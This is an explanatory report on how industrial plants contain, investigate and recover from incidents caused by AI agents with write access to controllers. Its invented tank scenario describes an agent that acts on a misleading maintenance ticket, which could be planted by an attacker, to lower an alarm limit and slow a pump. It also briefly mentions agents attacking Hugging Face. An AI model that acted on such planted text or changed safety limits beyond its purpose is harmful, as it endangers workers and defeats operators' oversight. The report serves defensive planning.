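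Engineers call the alternative bumpless transfer. At the moment of switching, the controller temporarily changes the fixed part of its rule from 40 to −20, so that the result matches the valve's actual position:

−20 + 40 = 20 per cent open.

It then moves the fixed part back to 40 gradually, say over five minutes. The valve opens smoothly, but the correction is slower. With customers drawing 40 litres a second, the level falls about another 6 centimetres before it starts to recover. That drop is acceptable at 1.60 metres, but it might not be in a tank that is almost empty, where an operator may prefer the jump.

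Many controllers also add up past errors and open the valve further the longer an error lasts. If such a controller kept adding while the agent controlled the valve, it might open the valve fully when it took over again. To prevent this, the controller has to keep adjusting its running total to match the valve's actual position while something else controls the valve. Switching to manual can cause a similar problem, because the manual setting may still be the last number somebody typed, perhaps months ago.

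CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for AI systems that "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and for a fallback to conventional or manual control. Their guidance doesn't explain how the transfer should work. A plant that has never tested switching to its fallback may discover during an emergency that the switch causes a jump in control output.

### Three companies that lost part of their systems

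In each of the following cases, a company had to cope with an abrupt change to systems its operations relied on, though none of the cases involved an AI agent.

In March 2008, an engineer updated the software on one computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The Washington Post (2008) reports that restarting the computer also reset data on the control system. Safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the nuclear fuel and shut down the reactor for 48 hours, although the water level had not fallen.

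According to a company spokeswoman, technicians knew that some business and control computers communicated in both directions, but the engineer who installed the update didn't know that the software synchronised their data. Staff had found the connection while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet dealt with it. Afterwards, they physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

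At Hatch, a sudden loss of data caused an emergency shutdown, but the planned removal of the same link presumably made the plant safer. A plant could come to depend on an agent's data in a similar way. If a controller uses a flow forecast that the agent writes every minute, cutting off the agent may make the forecast drop to zero, and the controller could respond as if the flow had stopped.

A precautionary shutdown can itself cause harm, as Colonial Pipeline's did in May 2021. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, had hit the company's business computers. Chief executive Joseph Blount told a US Senate committee that staff shut down the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the control systems. A control-room supervisor ordered the shutdown within about an hour of an employee finding the ransom note. The pipeline supplied nearly half the fuel used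 on the US East Coast and stayed closed for about five days. Many filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

It is hard to say whether the decision was right. Staff didn't know how far the attackers had got, and an attack on the controls of a fuel pipeline could have been much worse than a shortage. If the company had better understood how its business and control networks connected, it might have isolated the pipeline and kept it running. CISA describes two easier cases. Shutting down early can limit the harm to lost money if an intruder has reached the safety network, and the plant can continue if the compromised machine is an engineering workstation that isn't connected to anything.

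When ransomware spread through its computers in March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro isolated its plants from the network and kept many of them running with more manual work. The company reported at the time that its smelters were producing close to normally, but the division that presses aluminium into profiles fell to about half its usual output in the first days. Operators also have a strong reason to keep a smelter running, because the molten material in its cells can solidify within hours of losing power.

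Norsk Hydro could operate manually because enough staff knew how to do the work without the usual systems, but the recovery still cost hundreds of millions of kroner. A company that had let an agent handle its scheduling for five years might no longer have staff who could do this.

### When a safety check opens a new route

After disconnecting an agent, staff have to check what it changed, and the checks can create new connections. In their Safety Graph study, Podder and colleagues found one such check that let an attacker cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

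The simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical engineering benchmark with five main units, including a reactor and a compressor. An attacker in the office network could cause an initial pressure fault, but that fault led to a reactor rupture only when the model included the plant's safety response.

The documented response to a failed pressure sensor has six steps. In the third, an operator inspects the PLC's program from an engineering workstation that is normally offline. Connecting the workstation let the attacker reach it, and the attacker could then use it to change the PLC's pressure settings. In the simulation, the reactor eventually ruptured. To the operator, the response could still appear to end in a normal recovery.

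Skipping the inspection removed the attacker's route, but the inspection is still needed to find faulty or altered programs. When the simulated operator carried out only two of the six steps, the model predicted contamination. The researchers recommend keeping the workstation isolated during the diagnosis or protecting it with extra security controls. When they made it unreachable in the model, the attacker's plan failed.

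Besides the attacker's initial foothold in the office network, the result assumes that the attacker uses only known weaknesses, that each step of the safety procedures has one of two outcomes, and that the network doesn't change during the analysis. It also assumes that the analysts have accurate information about the network's weaknesses, its equipment and the possible faults. The model determines whether a route exists, but not how likely an attacker is to find it or whether an operator would notice in time. A plant whose firewall already protected its workstation wouldn't have had this route.

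The study is a good reason to look for such side effects, even though it can't show how common they are. The search is fast once someone has built the model, taking 0.8 seconds for this plant, with 32 faults and about 190 safety steps. Collecting the information takes far longer, and experts had to confirm what a language model had extracted from reports.

The same thing could happen after a plant disconnects an agent. An engineer might plug in a laptop to compare the controller's program with a saved copy, or the supplier might ask for remote access to find out what went wrong. These connections are probably harmless if the agent made a mistake, but if an attacker manipulated the agent and is still in the network, they may gain more control over the plant through the laptop than the agent had.

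### Which containment actions can be automatic

An attacker's agent may act faster than a plant can find the right person to approve a response, so there is a good case for letting software take some containment actions itself. CISA doesn't rule this out, but warns that tools that block too broadly may interfere with operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose an agent sends 7,300 commands a year, of which about 7 are dangerous. A detector catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

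- 7.3 × 0.9 = about 7 justified alarms a year
- 7,293 × 0.01 = about 73 false alarms a year

The detector would disconnect the agent about 80 times a year, and more than 90 per cent of those disconnections would be unnecessary. The plant can tolerate that many if each one only returns the PLC to its usual setpoint and slightly raises the pumping bill. If each alarm shut down a reactor, managers would switch the detector off within a month.

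The number of false alarms depends partly on how the detector works. CISA distinguishes baseline-based detection, which learns normal behaviour from past data, from specification-based detection, which defines valid behaviour in advance. A baseline has to include every way the plant operates, so a detector that learned from three months of normal running may flag the first cold start or annual cleaning as an attack, when an interruption is especially unwelcome. A specification such as "the agent never writes to alarm limits" is less flexible but easier to test, and seems the better trigger for automatic action.

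Atos would automate routine, low-impact and reversible actions within strict limits, and require review or approval for higher-impact ones. That is a sensible starting point, but whether an action is reversible depends on the process. Restoring a revoked account takes a minute, but a batch that spoils in the meantime can't be recovered. The stricter test used in the table is whether engineers know how the action will affect the process in every operating state.

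| Action | Who decides at the time | What the plant has to establish beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agent's new commands but let it keep reading | Software | The last values are safe to hold, or a conventional controller takes over |
| Revoke the agent's own account | Software | Nobody else uses the account and no controller needs its data |
| Return one control loop to its conventional program | Software, if tests covered every operating state; otherwise an operator | The transfer is smooth and the controller's sensor is reliable |
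| Cut the link between office and plant | A named person on shift | How long the plant can run without it |
| Isolate the operators' screens or a controller | An operator | Staff have another way to see and control the process |
| Shut the process down | An operator, apart from the safety system's own trips | The shutdown is safe from the current state and upstream plants can cope |

Refusing new commands is the easiest action to automate, but even this can be harmful if the next command would have restored a pump. The software should therefore alert an operator whenever it acts and show which values the agent has left in place. Without that information, automation could slow the response, because staff who see a message that the system has contained the agent may think the danger has passed.

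Even when a person has to decide on an action, the plant can do most of the preparation in advance. CISA wants response plans to define when and where staff should disconnect systems and who has the authority to do so. It also wants security teams and operators to work out together which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. The answer may change with the season or the product. A waterworks that can run for two days without its office link in winter may manage only a few hours during a summer heatwave, when high demand empties the tanks faster.

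## A plant's response to an agent incident, step by step

In this invented incident at a chemical plant, the tank from the slower overflow example holds a flammable, toxic liquid. As before, it has 10 cubic metres of free space at minute 0, when an AI agent told to save electricity slows the pump from 60 to 30 cubic metres an hour. The tank gains 0.5 cubic metres a minute and would overflow at minute 20.

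Nobody notices at first, because ten minutes earlier the agent lowered the limit of the pump's low-flow alarm. The high-level alarm sounds at minute 10, when 5 cubic metres of space are left. If nobody acts, the trip will start to close the inlet at minute 18.

### Stopping the inflow

The operator on shift makes the first decision alone. The screen shows 60 cubic metres an hour entering, 30 leaving and a rising level. These readings are consistent, so the operator treats the tank as filling before knowing why the pump slowed.

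The operator decides to close the inlet valve, which the agent has no permission to move. Speeding up the pump would disturb production least, but the pump may have slowed because of a fault, and whatever slowed it could slow it again.

Closing the inlet sends the problem upstream, so the operator first calls the colleague who runs the reactor that feeds the tank. The operator needs to know where the liquid will go, whether the reactor can slow down safely, and whether anyone is working on the pipe. A vessel between the reactor and the tank has 20 cubic metres of spare room, and the reactor needs 20 minutes to wind down to idling. If its output falls steadily from 1 cubic metre a minute to nothing, the vessel receives:

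20 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10 cubic metres.

That fits, but if the reactor needed 50 minutes, the vessel would receive 25 cubic metres and overflow, so the operator would also have to restore some of the pump's speed.

The inflow stops at minute 13, when the tank has gained 6.5 cubic metres and has room for 3.5 more. If nobody had answered the call, the operator should still have closed the inlet by a time fixed in the plan, perhaps minute 15. The trip would have closed it a few minutes later, so engineers should already know that the reactor can tolerate the closure.

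The process is not yet in a safe state. The pump is still removing 0.5 cubic metres a minute, which returns the tank to its original level at minute 26. The operator then warns the downstream unit and stops the pump. The staff can hold the whole process without harm only once the reactor reaches idling at minute 33.

### The first hour

While the operator deals with the tank, other people have decisions to make.

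| Minute | Who decides | Information | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Shift supervisor | A tank of toxic liquid may overflow | Clear people from the area and stop nearby work |
| 13 | Operator | The upstream vessel has enough room | Close the inlet |
| 14 | Shift supervisor | The pump's last command came from the agent's account | Block the agent's write access |
| 16 | Safety engineer | Two separate level sensors agree | Accept the level reading |
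| 18 | Security lead | An authorised account sent a dangerous command | Look for an intruder and save records |
| 28 | Agent owner | The agent has stored a command for minute 45 | Suspend that command |
| 40 | Agent owner | Staff have compared every value on the agent's list | Report all the changes to the supervisor |

The supervisor clears the area before anyone has confirmed the danger, because a false alarm would only interrupt work. Someone then counts the people at the assembly point. The supervisor calls the emergency services if liquid or vapour escapes, if anyone is hurt or missing, or if the tank is nearly full and the staff cannot determine its level. None of these happens here, but the supervisor warns the site's own fire team.

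The safety engineer confirms the level with a second sensor wired to its own dial in the control room, so nobody has to go near the liquid. The reading also falls at the expected rate with the inlet closed and the pump running.

The supervisor blocks the agent with a labelled switch on its gateway, and the operator puts the pump in manual. The switch cuts off the agent's commands but leaves the model running, so the agent owner can still copy its temporary memory. The owner also sends a harmless test command from the agent's account to check that the controller refuses it.

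The plant's inventory lists 14 values that the agent can change. The agent owner first looks for stored commands, finds one that would slow the pump on a second tank at minute 45, and asks the operator to suspend it. Staff then compare the 14 values with their normal settings and find two more changes, to the pump's speed and to its low-flow alarm limit, which is now 25 cubic metres an hour instead of 45. Staff record each altered value before they correct it.

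The security lead tells the operators which readings an intruder could have falsified and checks whether anyone else has used the agent's account. The agent owner calls the vendor and asks whether it has recently changed the model. The owner also asks the vendor to keep its records and to keep the current version of the model available for tests. If the vendor offers to connect remotely, the owner should decline until the security lead agrees.

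### Who may decide what

The five roles need limits as well as duties, or two people may give conflicting orders.

| Role | Can decide alone | Needs agreement for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any action on the process that makes it safer | Restarting the process |
| Shift supervisor | Clearing the area, blocking the agent, calling the emergency services | Ending the emergency |
| Safety engineer | Refusing a restart because protection is unproven | Bypassing any protection |
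| Security lead | Blocking office accounts and saving office records | Any action on a controller or an operator's screen |
| Agent owner | Stopping the agent and saving its records | Reconnecting it |

The agent owner is the employee responsible for what the agent is allowed to do. The owner knows the agent's permissions best but probably also proposed buying it, so they shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it can return to service.

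A small plant may not have five people available. Public Safety Canada accepts that one person may fill several roles, as long as the organisation assigns those roles before an incident. At night, the operator and supervisor may be the only ones on site, with the others on the telephone, so they need written authority to carry out all the steps for the first 15 minutes themselves. Public Safety Canada also notes that a response may need the specialists who commissioned the equipment, and some of them may now work for another company.

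### How restoration can displace investigation

Within a few hours, managers will want to resume production. The quickest way is to load the saved settings into the controller, start the pump and open the inlet. But loading the saved settings would erase the altered alarm limit, which may be the only sign that the agent changed more than the pump.

*Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Katulić, Sumina and colleagues, 2026) reports on Croatian system integrators, the companies that install and maintain control systems for plant owners. Participants said that owners usually call them after an incident and want the system running again as soon as possible. The integrators typically restore a backup or reinstall a system image without first looking for the root cause, and they bring in outside specialists only if they can't solve the problem themselves.

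Contracts make this worse because they rarely say who should monitor the system or respond to an incident, so most participants considered the owner responsible for security after handover. Some owners also prefer not to have a record of an incident. One owner tried to explain the cost of replacing ransomware-infected equipment as the cost of installing 100 metres of cable.

Katulić and colleagues held three focus groups with only 11 people from four companies, and they present the results as participants' accounts, not as a measure of how common these practices are. The participants also had a reason to blame owners, who were not there to reply. None of the findings concerns AI agents. Still, the behaviour is understandable, because a stopped plant loses money every hour and an investigation may find nothing.

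Katulić and colleagues recommend procedures that specify in advance who preserves evidence and how the owner, integrator and equipment vendor coordinate the restoration. For an agent incident, a plant would benefit from a simple rule that nobody restores a controller until a named person has copied its contents, unless the delay would endanger someone. Copying one controller may take minutes, and a lost program or setting may be impossible to reconstruct.

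### What the records show

The security lead and the control engineers start by saving the evidence that will disappear soonest, such as the agent's temporary memory and the vendor's logs. The plant's database of past measurements may discard detail as data age, so engineers export the full record for the day. They copy the controller's program and settings from a workstation that stays off the office network.

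Each record answers a different question about the tank:

- The controller's log records that the agent's account slowed the pump at minute 0.
- The process history confirms that the outflow fell from 60 to 30 cubic metres an hour within a minute, so the pump did obey.
- The gateway's log lists only connections from the agent's own computer, which makes it less likely that somebody else used the account.
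- The agent's instructions and the material it read show why it acted.
- The tool calls and replies show every change it attempted, including any that failed.
- The model version and its settings allow engineers to repeat the run.

The cause was a maintenance ticket. A contractor had written that a low-flow alarm was faulty and that its limit should be 25 until someone replaced it. The note was about another pump with a similar number, but the agent applied it to this one. Its instructions were to keep every flow above the alarm limit, so it treated 30 cubic metres an hour as acceptable.

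The evidence would look the same if an attacker had planted the ticket. But the ticketing system's history shows that the contractor wrote it six weeks earlier, and the contractor confirms this by phone. The plant can reasonably conclude that the agent made a mistake.

Engineers also compare the controller with a trusted copy. The digital fingerprint of the control program matches, but on many controllers the fingerprint doesn't cover stored values such as alarm limits, so the engineers compare the settings line by line. They find one difference, which is unrelated to the agent. An engineer had lengthened a delay in the spring to fix a problem and never updated the copy. Restoring the copy without this comparison would have brought the problem back.

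### Hidden damage and suspect product

A tank can be damaged even if it didn't overflow. Liquid rose closer than usual to the vents and seals near the top, so maintenance staff check them for leaks. They inspect the inlet pipe's joints because the valve closed against a full flow, and listen to the pump for worn bearings. The upstream vessel and the reactor also need checking. The reactor slowed down at short notice and may contain material that hasn't finished reacting.

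The product may be faulty even if all the equipment is sound. From minute 0 to minute 26, the downstream unit received half its usual flow. If it kept adding a second ingredient at the normal rate, the mixture contained twice the usual amount of that ingredient per litre from the tank. The plant should hold everything it has made since the last good laboratory test before minute 0. Holding only what it made after the alarm would miss ten minutes of bad product.

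### Restarting the process

Restarting the process and reconnecting the agent should be separate decisions because they depend on different knowledge. Staff need to know the plant's condition before they restart the process, but they don't need to know why the agent acted as long as it stays disconnected.

The shift supervisor and the safety engineer could require all of the following:

1. Two independent measurements agree on the tank's level.
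2. Every value that the agent can change is at its approved setting, and no stored commands from the agent remain.
3. The controller's program matches the trusted copy, or an engineer can explain each difference.
4. The high-level alarm, low-flow alarm and trip have all worked in a test that starts at the sensor.
5. Maintenance staff have inspected the equipment that ran outside its usual conditions.
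6. The units upstream and downstream are ready.
7. The security lead has found no sign of an intruder, or has contained the intruder well enough for operations to accept the remaining risk.
8. Each shift has enough people to run the process without the agent.

The seventh condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody can prove that an intruder is absent. A plant might have to restart a water supply within hours and accept more uncertainty than it would for a solvent tank that can wait a week. Whoever makes that decision should write down the reasons.

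### Reconnecting the agent

Before reconnecting the agent, the plant also needs to find the cause and remove it. In this case, staff correct the ticket and revoke the agent's permission to change alarm limits. Revoking the permission is more useful, because the next misleading ticket will be worded differently.

Engineers then repeat the incident on a simulated tank, using the same model version, instructions and ticket. One run isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the ticket misleads the agent in one run out of 20. The chance that ten runs all go well is:

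0.95 × 0.95 × … (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ = about 60 per cent.

The engineers would probably see nothing wrong. They would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. They should first run the old arrangement until the error appears, to confirm that they have found the cause, and then run the corrected one at least as many times. The test should also include tickets with other mistakes, or it will only show that the agent can handle this mistake.

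After the tests, the agent could spend a few weeks only making recommendations, which operators would compare with their own decisions. It would then regain write access to one value at a time. The safety engineer, the security lead and the manager responsible for the process should all agree to each step. If investigators never find the cause, or the vendor has withdrawn the model version involved, the cautious choice is to leave the agent without write access. The plant loses some electricity savings, but that matters much less than preventing another near-overflow of toxic liquid.

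### One event and several reporting clocks

Few reporting duties are likely to apply to this incident, because it involved no spill, injury or intruder. Suppose instead that the tank overflows at 02:20 on a Monday, a hospital admits two workers at 04:00, and on Wednesday at 09:00 the security lead finds that an intruder planted the ticket. The table lists the main reporting deadlines for a plant in the United States or the European Union.

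| Report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: hazardous release, to the National Response Center | Knowledge of a release above the listed quantity | Immediate | Monday, 02:20 |
| US: injury, to the workplace safety agency OSHA | Admission to hospital | 24 hours, or 8 after a death | Tuesday, 04:00 |
| US: cyber incident, to CISA under the pending rule | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Saturday, 09:00, if the rule were in force |
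| US: disclosure to investors, for listed companies | A decision that the cyber incident is material | Four business days | The following Wednesday, if managers decide on Thursday |
| EU: major accident, under the Seveso III directive | The accident | As soon as practicable | Monday |
| EU: significant cyber incident, under the NIS2 directive | Awareness of the incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | From Tuesday, 02:20 |
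| EU: serious AI incident, under the AI Act | Awareness of the incident | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably none before December 2027 |

Other rules can add to this list. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2020 rule requires plants to report an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone within eight hours. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. States and EU member countries may set stricter limits, so a lawyer should check the plant's list every year.

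The US requirement to report cyber incidents to CISA, created by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), is not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, most private companies can report to CISA voluntarily.

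CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). They would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would also have to keep incident records for two years (Infosecurity Magazine, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026), and a plant could adopt that period now for its agent's records. Companies have complained about overlapping duties, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says the final rule has to fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). According to National Law Review, a report to another federal agency may be enough if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

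Under CIRCIA, the cause affects whether the plant has to report. The definition quoted by National Law Review, like the one NIST uses, requires a lack of lawful authority, so it probably doesn't cover an authorised agent that misreads a genuine ticket. If an intruder planted the ticket, the definition probably applies, and the 72 hours would start on Wednesday in the example, when the plant has reason to believe there was an intruder. NIS2 doesn't require malice, so a plant could have to send its early warning by Tuesday, and would only have to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act.

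### When the EU will treat an agent's failure as a serious incident

The AI Act's reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for them. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

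The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73, outside the chapter that contains most of the postponed obligations. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that the postponement includes Article 6, which defines them. Article 73 will therefore probably apply to few incidents before December 2027. It may not apply to some agents until later, since Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market.

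It is also unclear whether the tank's agent would count as high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't list chemical plants. Under the product laws, the draft guidelines count an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, even if its purpose is efficiency. Mondaq gives the example of software that improves a household gas appliance's combustion efficiency but could cause an explosion. An energy-saving agent that can overfill a tank poses a similar danger, but it would also have to be part of a product those laws cover.

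The AI system's provider, rather than the plant, has the main duty to report an incident, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). But the plant often learns of the incident first. A company that uses a high-risk system has to inform the provider immediately, and the time limit for reporting can run from the moment that company becomes aware of the incident. Calling the provider in the first hour therefore helps with both the reporting duty and the investigation.

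The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July amendments. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system and a single failure. If one agent had changed the alarm limit and another had then slowed the pump, each vendor could plausibly say that its system had done nothing dangerous.

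A company that supplies the most capable general-purpose models has its own reporting duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and warns that future incidents may not be reportable. In the United States, federal law appears to impose no general duty on a plant to report an AI failure as such. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires reports from the developers of the largest models, not from the plants that use them.

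### An exercise that tests the plan

Public Safety Canada recommends exercises to find out how an organisation really responds. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through the incident. This is inexpensive and would quickly reveal problems such as nobody having the vendor's emergency number. It can't measure how long the work takes, because people only describe tasks such as comparing the settings and don't carry them out.

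The exercise needs a spare controller connected to a simulated tank. The organisers use the agent's account to slow the pump, change an alarm limit and store a command to run at minute 45. They also change a value that the account can write to but that is missing from the inventory, to test whether the inventory is complete. They don't tell the participants whether the cause is an agent error or an attacker. The targets below suit the invented tank, and the times are measured from the high-level alarm.

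| Result | When the organisers stop the clock | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the inflow | The simulated flow reaches zero | 5 minutes |
| Time to block the agent | The controller refuses a test command from its account | 5 minutes |
| Time to confirm the level | Staff have two readings from independent sensors | 8 minutes |
| Time to a safe state | The inlet is closed, the pump is off and the reactor is idling | 25 minutes |
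| Time to identify all changed values | Staff have listed all four changes | 35 minutes, before the stored command runs |
| Evidence saved before restoration | Staff are about to correct the first value | A record of every altered value found so far |
| Time to list the reporting deadlines | The list includes what starts each clock | 60 minutes |

The organisers should repeat the exercise with a night shift, and once with the agent owner unreachable. They should also continue past the first hour and ask the participants to approve a restart while one condition is still unmet, such as a trip that has not been tested, to see whether anyone refuses.

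Staff may miss a target because the agent has write access to too many values. If they take 50 minutes to find every changed value on a tank that can overflow in 20, cutting the number of values the agent can change from 14 to 4 would probably save more time than another rehearsal.
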